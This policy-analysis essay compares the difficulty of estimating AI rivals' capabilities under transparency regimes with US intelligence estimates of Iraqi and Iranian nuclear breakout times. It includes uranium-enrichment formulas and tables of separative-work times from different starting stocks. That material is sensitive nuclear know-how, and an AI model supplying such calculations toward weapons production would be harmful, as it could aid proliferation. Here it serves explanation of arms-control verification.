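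Analysts also use scores to estimate how far China is behind, by counting the months between an American model first reaching a given level and a Chinese model matching it. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, estimated that the American lead was "at least several months" and called such estimates necessarily uncertain. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because it wants tighter export controls and attributes much of China's closeness to smuggled chips and distillation. But a lag of months fits the best-known case, in which DeepSeek appeared to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training computation.

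These comparisons use the dates on which models became available. A developer may finish a model long before releasing it, so

measured lag = true lag + Chinese delay − American delay,

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose the measured lag is six months. If Chinese companies hold their models back for five months and American companies for one, the true lag is two months. If the delays are the other way round, it is ten. A company may also never release its best model, in which case its delay has no end and the measured lag says nothing about that model.

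American and Chinese companies now hold some models back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. Foreign analysts knew the model existed because Anthropic announced it, but another company could have kept it secret. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models proprietary. If so, open-weight models, which outsiders can examine most closely, would become a poorer guide to what China has.

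Released models show only the minimum a rival can do, so testing more of them does not provide the estimate of its maximum capability that worst-case planning requires. The gap between released and unreleased models matters most when a developer uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research, because it could then make several rounds of progress before outsiders had anything to test.

Spies could in principle reach unreleased models directly. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks that if the United States were ahead, its security would probably not stop China from following technical developments inside American projects. A large algorithmic breakthrough could still surprise China, though Delaney thinks this unlikely because progress has been fairly steady so far. Many influential people in China also doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence,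 meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field, so Chinese officials might not act on accurate reports that superintelligence was close.

### How much openness would leak

Two governments could reduce this ignorance by agreeing to let each other see their research. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes several ways to do this. Under "total research transparency", developers would publish nearly all their algorithms and code, but keep model weights and much of the training data inside monitored data centres. Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside a guarded site with American and Chinese auditors, and the public would see only redacted reports. The researchers would still go home, where they could share what they remembered. "Algorithmic security" would prevent this by keeping researchers and auditors inside the site and cutting off almost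 all their communication with the outside.

Romeo Dean, who worked on the scenario, estimated in August 2026 how much progress would leak to covert projects in each case, and how much of the information needed for safety decisions would reach the wider world:

| Regime | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | All progress leaked | Safety information available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
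| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

Dean assumes that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and data and half from more training computation, and that a covert project benefits from the second half only by stealing weights. Under total transparency, 67 per cent of the first half and 10 per cent of the second would leak, or about 38 per cent of all progress. This result is sensitive to the even split. The leak would be 56 per cent if algorithms and data accounted for 80 per cent of progress, and 21 per cent if they accounted for 20 per cent.

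These estimates are one author's judgements. The transparency plan, which supplies the leak rates for algorithms, calls them very rough and says its authors are not security experts. *Additional Research for Plan A*, another supplement, says that the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. The estimates also leave out how long each leak would take, which matters a great deal for breakout time because a violator gains more from a method it gets within a week than from one it gets after two years.

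Openness about AI research can both help and undermine an agreement. In one episode of *AI 2040*, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on models that keep learning as they work. Companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice, so foreign governments don't have to guess what the company has found. But anyone running a covert project can read and use the same results. Openness also reassures governments only partly, because a covert project would publish nothing.

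Secrecy may reassure a fearful rival less than the table suggests. Under total transparency, a planner can assume that a violator has nearly all the published methods, and is unsure only about what the violator has invented in secret. Under algorithmic security, the planner also has to guess how much has leaked. A planner who assumes the worst will guess that everything has leaked, and will estimate much the same breakout time as under total transparency. Secrecy could therefore slow a violator down without changing that planner's policy.

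The transparency plan would deal with leaks mainly by limiting algorithmic research, which leaves fewer new methods to leak. Governments would get more of their progress from extra computation, which they can guard more easily. A stricter option in *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would ban large-scale AI research altogether. Under either option, a state would keep what it already knew when it signed. Dean's percentages cover only progress made under the agreement, so they omit the advantage of a state that had kept its best methods private until then.

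## Iraq: estimates too low before 1991 and too high in 2002

In 1990, American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was further from a nuclear bomb than it was, and in 2002 they thought it was rebuilding a nuclear programme that had ended in 1991. Investigators later got access to the sites, the scientists and many of the documents, so the estimates can be compared with what Iraq was doing.

### The surprise of 1991

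To make a bomb from uranium, a state must first enrich it, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment is usually the slowest step, so analysts based their estimates of Iraq's breakout time mainly on when it would have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the agencies judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They based this on not having detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme, according to the 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, had given no warning either. Its inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared and reported none missing.

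After the war, IAEA inspectors found enrichment components that Iraq had not declared. When they confronted Iraq in the early summer of 1991, it admitted to large enrichment programmes. Its engineers had pursued several methods at once, including electromagnetic separation and gas centrifuges. Iraq disclosed much more in 1995, after Hussein Kamil defected. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's military industries.

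Iraq had also started a crash programme in 1990 to build a single bomb from highly enriched reactor fuel, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied and the IAEA was inspecting. Iraq's own plants had produced very little enriched uranium, so the Washington Post (2003) was misleading when it reported, attributing the claim to UN inspectors, that Iraq had enriched nearly enough for a bomb before the war interrupted the work.

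| Basis | First bomb, or material for one |
|---|---|
| American estimate of November 1990 | Late 1990s |
| Iraqi plans for its own enrichment plants | Mid-1990s |
| Iraqi plan for the crash programme | April 1991 |

The two Iraqi dates were targets that Iraq would probably have missed. But in November 1990 American analysts thought Iraq needed at least six years, while Iraqi planners were working to a deadline five months away. The analysts wrongly inferred a long breakout time from the lack of a visible enrichment programme, when Iraq's fastest route used uranium that other countries had already enriched.

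### A clock with an unknown start

Through the mid-1990s the agencies estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a weapon, assuming some foreign help. But they did not know whether Saddam had already decided to begin. In October 1997 an interagency nuclear committee noted that six years had passed since the war and that it couldn't be certain whether the five to seven years had begun. Iraq might be a year or less from having the material if it had resumed work in 1991, but it was still five to seven years away if it hadn't.

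Inspections ended in 1998, and in December 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps towards rebuilding. They changed their minds after learning in March 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. In October 2002, at the Senate's request, they set out their joint view in a National Intelligence Estimate, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). It gave different timelines depending on where Iraq got its material:

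| Assumption | Time to a first weapon |
|---|---|
| Iraq acquires enough fissile material abroad | Several months to a year |
| Iraq enriches its own uranium | 2007 to 2009 |
| Iraq enriches its own, gets suitable tubes in 2002 and has everything else it needs | 2005 to 2007 |

The agencies had moderate confidence in the second estimate and thought the last case much less likely. The first estimate is a length of time that starts only if Iraq obtains the material, while the others are calendar dates. An official asking how long Iraq needed could therefore find support for anything from a few months to seven years.

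The dates also do not fit well with when most agencies thought Iraq had started rebuilding. Counting five to seven years from October 2002 gives late 2007 to late 2009, which matches the main estimate. But most agencies thought rebuilding had begun around December 1998, and counting from then gives the end of 2003 to the end of 2005.

The agencies also worried that Iraq could take another shortcut by diverting its low-enriched uranium and enriching it to weapons grade before the next IAEA inspection. Iraq still had about two and a half tons of this uranium, enough feed for about two weapons. Inspectors knew exactly what was there, but they visited only once a year, so a diversion could go undetected for up to a year. Enriching the uranium would have required a working centrifuge plant, which Iraq did not have.

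The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear capabilities, but it saw no coherent programme and refused to project a timeline for work it did not see happening. INR came closest to the truth, though investigators later found even less than the limited effort it had described.

### The aluminium tubes

The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, where most of the government's nuclear expertise lay, thought they were for 81-millimetre rockets. Both agreed that Iraq could make centrifuges from them, but the centrifuges would have been poor, with only a fifth to a quarter of the capacity of a prototype Iraq had built with German help before 1991. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to produce one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, and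 the Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking the bomb had ever run so many.

Analysts could have tested at the time whether the tubes were for rockets. The WMD Commission found that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996. The Army specialists who told the CIA that the tubes were poorly suited to rockets did not know those dimensions. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The agencies also took the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27.

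The Energy Department nevertheless agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited other purchases and reports, later traced to forged documents, that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The estimate reported that "most agencies" agreed, which hid that they rejected important parts of each other's reasoning.

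After the invasion, the Defense Department and the CIA sent in the Iraq Survey Group, which worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to a CIA history. The group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to restart had "progressively decayed" since then, as the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. It judged that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. Iraq had also accepted lower-quality local tubes for its rockets, which counted against this view, but the group attributed the discrepancy to inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. Former officials said that Iraq could not have restarted the programme in 2002 even if Saddam had ordered it. So besides being wrong that the programme had restarted, the estimate of five to seven years may have been too short.

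### Why finding nothing did not reassure

The first error contributed to the second. Analysts knew that Iraq had hidden a large programme from them before 1991, and in 2002 they feared a similar surprise. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. When several human sources said Iraq had no banned weapons, intelligence officers tended to treat their reports as disinformation.

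The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had reversed the burden of proof by requiring evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a reliable, very well-placed human source could have convinced them that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear programme. After 1998 the CIA had no dedicated source of its own in Iraq reporting on weapons programmes.

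Their caution had some basis, because a failed search means little if the searchers had little chance of success. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a secret programme at 80 per cent and thinks inspectors would miss it nine times in ten. If they find nothing, the estimate should fall only to 78 per cent. If they would miss it just four times in ten, it should fall to 62 per cent. Repeated searches also add up, so ten independent ones, each with a one in ten chance of success, would bring the estimate down to 58 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

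But the estimate should never rise because inspectors found nothing, even if the rival is very good at hiding things. Some analysts made roughly this mistake when they treated the lack of evidence as a sign of successful deception. A government that had recently discovered a rival's hidden AI chips might likewise give too little weight to later inspections that found nothing.

### Saddam's two audiences

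Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was better evidence of hidden weapons than the inspectors' failure to find any, because a state with something to hide has more reason to obstruct. But Saddam also had a reason to obstruct them after his chemical weapons were gone, because he did not want Iran to find out. He believed that these weapons had saved Iraq from Iranian mass attacks in the 1980s and had helped deter the United States from marching on Baghdad in 1991.

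He also wanted to end UN sanctions, which were ruining the economy and which the Security Council had tied to disarmament. In July 1991, after inspections proved more intrusive than he had expected, he ordered the destruction of large numbers of undeclared weapons. Iraq failed to document the destruction, so it later had trouble proving what was gone.

Saddam therefore needed the Security Council to believe that he had disarmed and Iran to doubt it. Thorough inspections would have shown Iran, as well as the Council, that he had disarmed. He denied having the weapons but limited the inspectors' ability to confirm his denial, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded that his government "never got the balance right". Another reason Iraq resisted long-term monitoring early on, according to the group's report, was that the government equated the presence of inspectors with continued sanctions.

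Even a well-placed spy might not have uncovered the bluff. The WMD Commission reports that probably only six or seven senior officials knew that Saddam had halted the programmes. His generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, and many senior commanders apparently still believed that some chemical weapons remained. An agent among those commanders could have reported in good faith that the weapons existed. One source did tell American intelligence before the war that Iraq would never admit that it had no such weapons, because doing so would amount to suicide in the Middle East.

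American and British policy gave Saddam little reason to take that risk. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2017) points out that neither government tried to assure Saddam that he would stay in power if he disarmed. Jervis attributes this partly to their belief that Saddam would never give up his weapons programmes. He thinks more inspections would have come closer to exposing the double game but could never have proved that Iraq had disarmed.

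### Bad analysis or political pressure

The WMD Commission told President George W. Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements, the Arms Control Association reported. The commission thought it was reasonable to suspect Iraq, but criticised the agencies because they stopped testing that suspicion and failed to tell officials how little evidence they had. The agencies did not acknowledge until page 13 of the 2002 estimate that they knew even less about Iraq's current nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War. They also based new judgements on old ones without repeating the earlier doubts. One senior analyst said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from confidence about biological weapons, which came largely from a single source who had made up his story.

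The commission also found that analysts leaned towards worst-case assumptions because American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, but the estimate did not explain this. Officials could therefore mistake a deliberately pessimistic judgement for the agencies' best guess. The CIA was more open in its study of possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which described its own approach as aggressive.

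Jervis considered the inference that Iraq had active programmes very plausible but faulted the agencies for their certainty, according to *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, Hudson Institute's review of his 2010 book. In a passage from *Superforecasting* quoted by Econlib (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner use his argument to distinguish whether a judgement was reasonable from whether it was correct.

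The commission has the stronger case on the tubes, because the rocket's dimensions were available and analysts failed to look them up. The evidence favours Jervis on whether Saddam had disarmed, since even the commission accepted that considering this possibility would probably not have led analysts to the right answer. Considering it would at least have warned officials that the answer was in doubt.

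Others blame political pressure. Rovner (2012) attributes the flawed estimates to a complete collapse in relations between intelligence agencies and policymakers, and argues that pressure affected how the agencies used worst-case scenarios. But the commission found no evidence that anyone had changed a judgement under pressure, and the analysts it interviewed all denied doing so. Their denials are limited evidence, since people may not notice how a political climate affects them, and they have reason not to admit it if they do. An Energy Department analyst told the commission that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding.

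But pressure doesn't easily explain how the error began, because the dispute over the tubes started in 2001, before the administration's public campaign for war. The agencies also did not accept the president's claim that Iraq was an ally of al-Qaeda, according to the former CIA analyst Paul Pillar, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012). Pressure may still have had more effect on the nuclear question, where the evidence was ambiguous and most analysts already leaned towards the answer officials expected.

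Political pressure is a better explanation for why the error lasted. In the last month before the war, Saddam finally cooperated with inspectors, who found no weapons programmes, yet neither American nor British intelligence revised its estimates. Jervis suspects that American intelligence officers had realised by the end of 2002 that war was coming whatever they said, and had largely stopped doing serious work on the question.

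Public statements made the estimates sound more certain still. The classified estimate began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), omitted "We judge that". Albright (2003) recalls that Bush and senior officials widely described the tubes as key centrifuge parts and as evidence that Iraq would soon be able to make highly enriched uranium. The agencies' main estimate had been that Iraq was at least five years from having a weapon.

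Iraq is good evidence that an intelligence service can overcorrect after a surprise, and that a weak state's bluff can make the mistake worse. It provides little evidence of how often this happens. Jervis observes that people rarely scrutinise successes in detail, and that few would have noticed the agencies' excessive certainty if Saddam had turned out to have active programmes. Estimating an error rate would require cases chosen without regard to their outcomes, whereas Iraq became famous because the estimates were wrong.

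## Iran: four decades of changing estimates

Since at least 1984, politicians, journalists and intelligence agencies have predicted that Iran would build a nuclear bomb, often within a few years. As of December 2026, no government has published evidence that Iran has built one. Outsiders have never had the kind of access to Iran that eventually let investigators check earlier estimates about Iraq against what Iraq had been doing.

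Some of these predictions were careless. Many others seem to contradict each other only because they time different things.

### Three clocks

The uranium clock is the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Officials usually mean this by Iran's "breakout" time. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, compared with 0.7 per cent in natural uranium and less than 5 per cent in most reactor fuel.

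The device clock runs until Iran has a bomb that would work in a test, which requires uranium metal, a design and a reliable detonation system. The delivery clock runs until a missile can carry the bomb. Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, gave separate estimates for these two in a television interview in January 2012. He thought Iran would need about a year to produce a bomb and possibly another one to two years to make it deliverable.

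Engineers can work on the device while the centrifuges enrich the uranium, so the total time to a weapon is about as long as the slower of the two jobs, not the sum of both. Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that in 2015 American intelligence put each job at about a year, so Iran would have needed about one year for a weapon, not two. By the spring of 2022, State Department officials estimated that producing the uranium could take as little as a week, but that the other steps would still take about a year. The estimated time to a weapon had therefore hardly changed, even though the estimate for the uranium had fallen by 98 per cent.

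The time Iran needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb still mattered, even though a finished weapon would take longer. Iran enriched uranium in large plants that inspectors visited, but could do the remaining work in small workshops that nobody had found. Foreign governments therefore had their best chance to notice and respond before the weapons-grade uranium left the plant. By 2022, they might have had only a week to do so.

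### Who said how long, and until what

Most of the pre-2000 entries in the table below come from a timeline of warnings in The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* The other pre-2000 entries come from two websites that excerpted the same timeline, in Opinio Juris' *Iran Will Have the Bomb Soon! Really, This Time We Mean It!* (2012) and Cole's *Netanyahu 1992 Iran will have the bomb by 1997* (2012). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2007) published the comparison of the 2005 and 2007 estimates. Most of the later figures come from the Congressional Research Service, and the last three come from Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, a Reuters report from May 2026.

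| Date | Who | How long | Until what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | West German intelligence sources, in Jane's Defence Weekly | Production "entering its final stages" | Device |
| 1984 | US senator Alan Cranston | 7 years | Device |
| 1992 | Task force of House Republicans | Iran already has nearly all the parts | Two or three working weapons |
| 1992 | Israeli foreign minister Shimon Peres | By 1999 | Warhead |
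| 1995 | Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of parliament | 3 to 5 years | Ability to make a device |
| 1995 | Senior US and Israeli officials | About 5 years | Device |
| 1997 | Experts cited by the Monitor | 8 to 10 years | Device |
| 2005 | US intelligence | Unlikely before the early to mid 2010s | Device |
| 2007 | US intelligence | Probably 2010 to 2015 | Uranium for one bomb |
| Before the 2015 deal | Obama administration | 2 to 3 months | Uranium for one bomb |
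| Under the 2015 deal | Obama administration | At least a year | Uranium for one bomb |
| February 2021 | Secretary of State Antony Blinken | Months, or weeks if Iran went further | Uranium for one bomb |
| March 2022 | State Department official | As little as a week | Uranium for one bomb |
| March 2023 | General Mark Milley | Several months | Device |
| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably less than a week | Uranium for one bomb |
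| Before the June 2025 strikes | US intelligence | 3 to 6 months | Device |
| After the June 2025 strikes | US intelligence | 9 to 12 months | Device |
| May 2026 | US intelligence | Unchanged | Device |

In the spring of 2025, American agencies estimated that Iran needed less than a week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb and three to six months to build one. Journalists often confuse the two measures. Israel National News' *US report* described the 2026 estimate of nine to twelve months as Iran's "breakout time", although it was for building a bomb. Anyone who compared it with the Defense Intelligence Agency's 2025 estimate of less than a week for the uranium would conclude that the strikes had lengthened the time about fortyfold or more, when the estimated time to build a bomb had only doubled or tripled.

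Some warnings don't estimate how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon. The month Reuters reported the estimate of nine to twelve months, the US energy secretary called Iran "frighteningly close" to a weapon, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 5/14/26* (2026). In 1998 Donald Rumsfeld told Congress that by 2003 Iran could have a missile able to reach the United States, but his forecast did not address whether Iran would have a nuclear warhead to put on it.

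Dates need checking too. Cole and Opinio Juris date Netanyahu's forecast to 1992. The Monitor originally did the same but has since corrected the year to 1995. With the wrong year, his forecast appears to expire between 1995 and 1997 instead of between 1998 and 2000.

The American estimates of 2005 and 2007 gave similar dates for an Iranian bomb, but they caused a political storm because the agencies had changed their view of Iran's intentions. In 2005, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, they had "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007 they had high confidence that it had stopped its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Treverton (2013), in *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a case study for the CIA, recounts that a nearly finished draft in June 2007 largely repeated the 2005 findings. The agencies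 then received new intelligence and began checking again.

A footnote in the 2007 estimate defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work. This excluded the declared enrichment at Natanz, which determined how soon Iran could have enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Many readers missed the footnote and thought the danger had passed. Critics attacked the writers' motives, but senior American officials still endorsed the estimate's main conclusions in 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Iran Nuclear NIE of 2007* (2010).

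### How to calculate the uranium clock

How quickly a state can enrich enough uranium for a bomb depends on how much uranium it has, how far it has already enriched it, how fast its centrifuges work, and how much material a bomb needs. For the last of these, the IAEA uses 25 kg of U-235, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent.

Centrifuges split a quantity of feed (F) into an enriched product (P) and waste (W). If f, p and w are the shares of U-235 in each, then

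F = P × (p − w) / (f − w), and W = F − P.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

Dividing the result by the centrifuges' yearly output gives the time. Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, manages very roughly 0.9 SWU a year. The 2015 deal allowed 5,060 of them to enrich uranium, so their combined output was about 4,550 SWU a year. With that capacity, the time to make 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium varies enormously with the starting material:

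| Starting material | U-235 left in waste | Uranium needed | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 6,100 kg | 5,400 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 0.7% | 840 kg | 1,460 SWU | Just under 4 months |
| 20% | 5% | 160 kg | 260 SWU | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 5 days |

The times are somewhat too short because they leave out the days or weeks that operators might need to rearrange the centrifuges. Operators can also choose how much U-235 to leave in the waste. Leaving more saves work but uses more uranium.

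Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, seven are U-235. Reaching 3.67 per cent means removing about 800 of the other atoms, and going from there to 90 per cent means removing fewer than 200 more. At 60 per cent, only about 1 per cent of the work of reaching 90 per cent remains, which is why Iran's decision to enrich to 60 per cent alarmed other governments so much.

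### How the 2015 deal produced a year

Before the deal, Iran had roughly 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges running and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, far more than the 840 kg needed for one bomb. The centrifuges could do about 9,000 SWU a year, so the 1,460 SWU needed for a bomb would take just under two months. With time added for rearranging the centrifuges, this agrees with the administration's estimate of two to three months.

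The deal cut the number of working centrifuges by about half. It also capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, enriched to 3.67 per cent. Only about 203 kg of that is uranium, which would yield less than 7 kg of weapons-grade material. Iran would have had to make the other 21 kg needed for a bomb from natural uranium. All this enrichment would take about 4,400 separative work units (SWU), or just under a year's work for 5,060 centrifuges.

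A one-year breakout time required both limits. Iran would have needed just under four months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb under the centrifuge limit alone, and about six months under the stock limit alone. An AI agreement that capped chips but let each side keep a nearly finished model would leave a similar gap.

The text of the deal does not mention a one-year minimum breakout time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2023). American negotiators used one year as a target when they bargained over centrifuges and stocks. This figure assumed that Iran would break out at its declared plants, so it gave no minimum for a covert route, which the US government thought more likely. American officials relied on inspectors and intelligence agencies to detect a covert attempt, and said they were confident that it would be detected.

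President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, when outsiders knew more about how quickly Iran could produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb than at almost any other time. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019, and the IAEA verified this. Doubt about how fast Iran could enrich at its declared plants doesn't explain why the deal failed.

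State Department officials later said that even a return to full compliance would have left Iran with a breakout time of less than a year, because it had learned to run better centrifuges in the meantime. Inspectors can't remove that knowledge by locking up the machines. Developers would likewise still know any training methods they discovered while an AI agreement was suspended.

### Why the dates kept receding

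Some estimated dates moved later because Iran's leaders stopped or limited work. They halted the weapons programme in 2003, and in October of that year they agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. In 2015 they accepted the limits of the nuclear deal. Each decision made an earlier projection of the programme's growth obsolete.

Foreign governments also sabotaged the programme. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz by changing how fast they spun. Iran replaced them, so the delay was temporary. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, but it is much harder to estimate how long their deaths delayed the programme.

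Iran had trouble with its centrifuges even without sabotage. In 2007 the American agencies thought Iran was very unlikely to have enough uranium for a weapon before the end of 2009 because of technical difficulties, and the State Department's intelligence bureau expected it to take until at least 2013. Foreign help could have shortened that time. The Forward's *With Each New Assessment, Iran’s Nuclear Clock Is Reset* reports that the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan helped Iran at least twice without American intelligence noticing, in the late 1980s and mid 1990s. Analysts who didn't know how much help Iran was getting could defend a wide range of dates.

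Many of the dates also depended on a decision to build a bomb, which Iran may never have made, so the same estimate could stay correct for years. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Congress in January 2012 that he did not know whether Iran would decide to build nuclear weapons. Panetta's estimate in 2012 and the American estimate in 2015 were both about a year. A newspaper that turned each into a calendar date would have predicted a bomb in 2013 and then in 2016, and readers would have concluded that the experts kept getting it wrong.

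The oldest American forecast that Treverton quotes was also conditional. In 1974 the agencies had "no doubt" that Iran would develop nuclear weapons if other countries had done so and the shah was still alive in the mid-1980s. He lost power in 1979 and died the next year.

### Were the early warnings wrong?

Defenders of the early warnings can argue that the warnings worked. Alarmed governments blocked equipment sales, imposed sanctions and sabotaged plants, so Iran missed dates it would otherwise have met. But this defence could excuse any failed forecast, even a baseless one, so it needs evidence for each forecast that someone acted in time to change the outcome.

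Some claims were about what Iran already had, so later sanctions could not have made them false. The Jane's report in 1984 followed a visit by West German engineers to the unfinished reactor at Bushehr, which didn't officially open until 2011. A reactor could supply plutonium, another bomb material, but Iran would also have needed a plant to separate it from the spent fuel. An official at the time, quoted by the blog Wide Asleep in America (2010), said there was no evidence that Iran was building one. In 1992, a House task force claimed with "98 percent certainty" that Iran already had almost all the parts for two or three weapons. Nothing published since has confirmed this.

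The defence is stronger for the forecasts of 1995. In 1997 the Monitor reported that American pressure on Iran's suppliers had forced Iran to change its timetable, and experts had moved the predicted date of a bomb from about 2000 to between 2005 and 2007. But satellite images showed that Iran was still building its enrichment plant at Natanz in early 2003. Iran was therefore probably never on course to have a bomb by about 2000, though the pressure may have delayed the plant as well.

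Iran's halt to its weapons work in 2003 is the best evidence that outside pressure worked. The American agencies attributed the halt mainly to international pressure, which followed an Iranian opposition group's disclosure of Natanz and another secret site in August 2002, and IAEA investigations of what Iran had failed to declare. The pressure did not depend on a correct prediction of when Iran would have a bomb. It stopped the weapons work but left Iran able to resume enrichment later, so it affected the device clock much more than the uranium clock.

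The people who gave early warnings were right to be suspicious. In 1992 Iran let IAEA inspectors visit every site they asked to see, and the inspectors reported that everything they saw was consistent with peaceful use. But American intelligence later concluded that Iran had run a secret enrichment programme for nearly two decades. Still, most of the dates the warnings predicted were inaccurate, and later action by governments explains only part of the error.

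The 2007 estimate was more accurate. The agencies expected Iran to become technically able to produce enough uranium for a bomb sometime between 2010 and 2015, and by the time of the 2015 deal it could have done so in two to three months. No one has shown that Iran produced weapons-grade material for a bomb, but the forecast was about what it would be able to do.

### The missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors.

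Until then outsiders had known Iran's declared stock almost exactly. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg when the attacks began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. They estimated the other 8 kg from what they knew of how the plants had been running. By the IAEA's yardstick the whole amount would be enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. (The Congressional Research Service describes the 440.9 kg as the weight of the gas. The IAEA's figure is for the uranium in the gas, and confusing the two would cut the number of bombs to about seven.)

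By November 2026 the agency could not say where any of this uranium was. It had also lost track of 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report. That total includes 184.1 kg at 20 per cent, which would be enough for one bomb by the calculation above.

The IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan the day before the attacks, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the attacks began. Diplomats think it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan. The IAEA has also had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges, so it cannot say how many centrifuges Iran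 has.

These gaps allow very different estimates. If rubble has buried the uranium and the strikes destroyed every centrifuge, Iran would have to dig out the uranium and replace the centrifuges before it could make much progress towards weapons-grade material. But if it can reach 49 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent and has about 830 IR-1 centrifuges in a hidden hall, it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about a month. Iran was running more than ten times as many centrifuges before the 2015 deal. No public evidence shows that such a hall exists, and American and Iranian officials said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, but no one outside Iran can rule out a hidden hall without inspections.

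Officials disagreed at first about how much damage the strikes had done. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman put it at one to two years. The later American estimates that Reuters obtained imply a delay of about six months in building a device. These figures are the time the strikes added, not the total time Iran would need to build a bomb.

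The strikes probably lengthened Iran's breakout time but made it much less certain. In May 2025 Iran was estimated to need less than a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, but inspectors were in the country almost every day and might have noticed if it had started. Now Iran may need much longer, but it could start without anyone noticing. A government that plans for the shortest plausible time may therefore feel little safer, even after destroying the three enrichment plants that it knew were operating.

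### How governments acted

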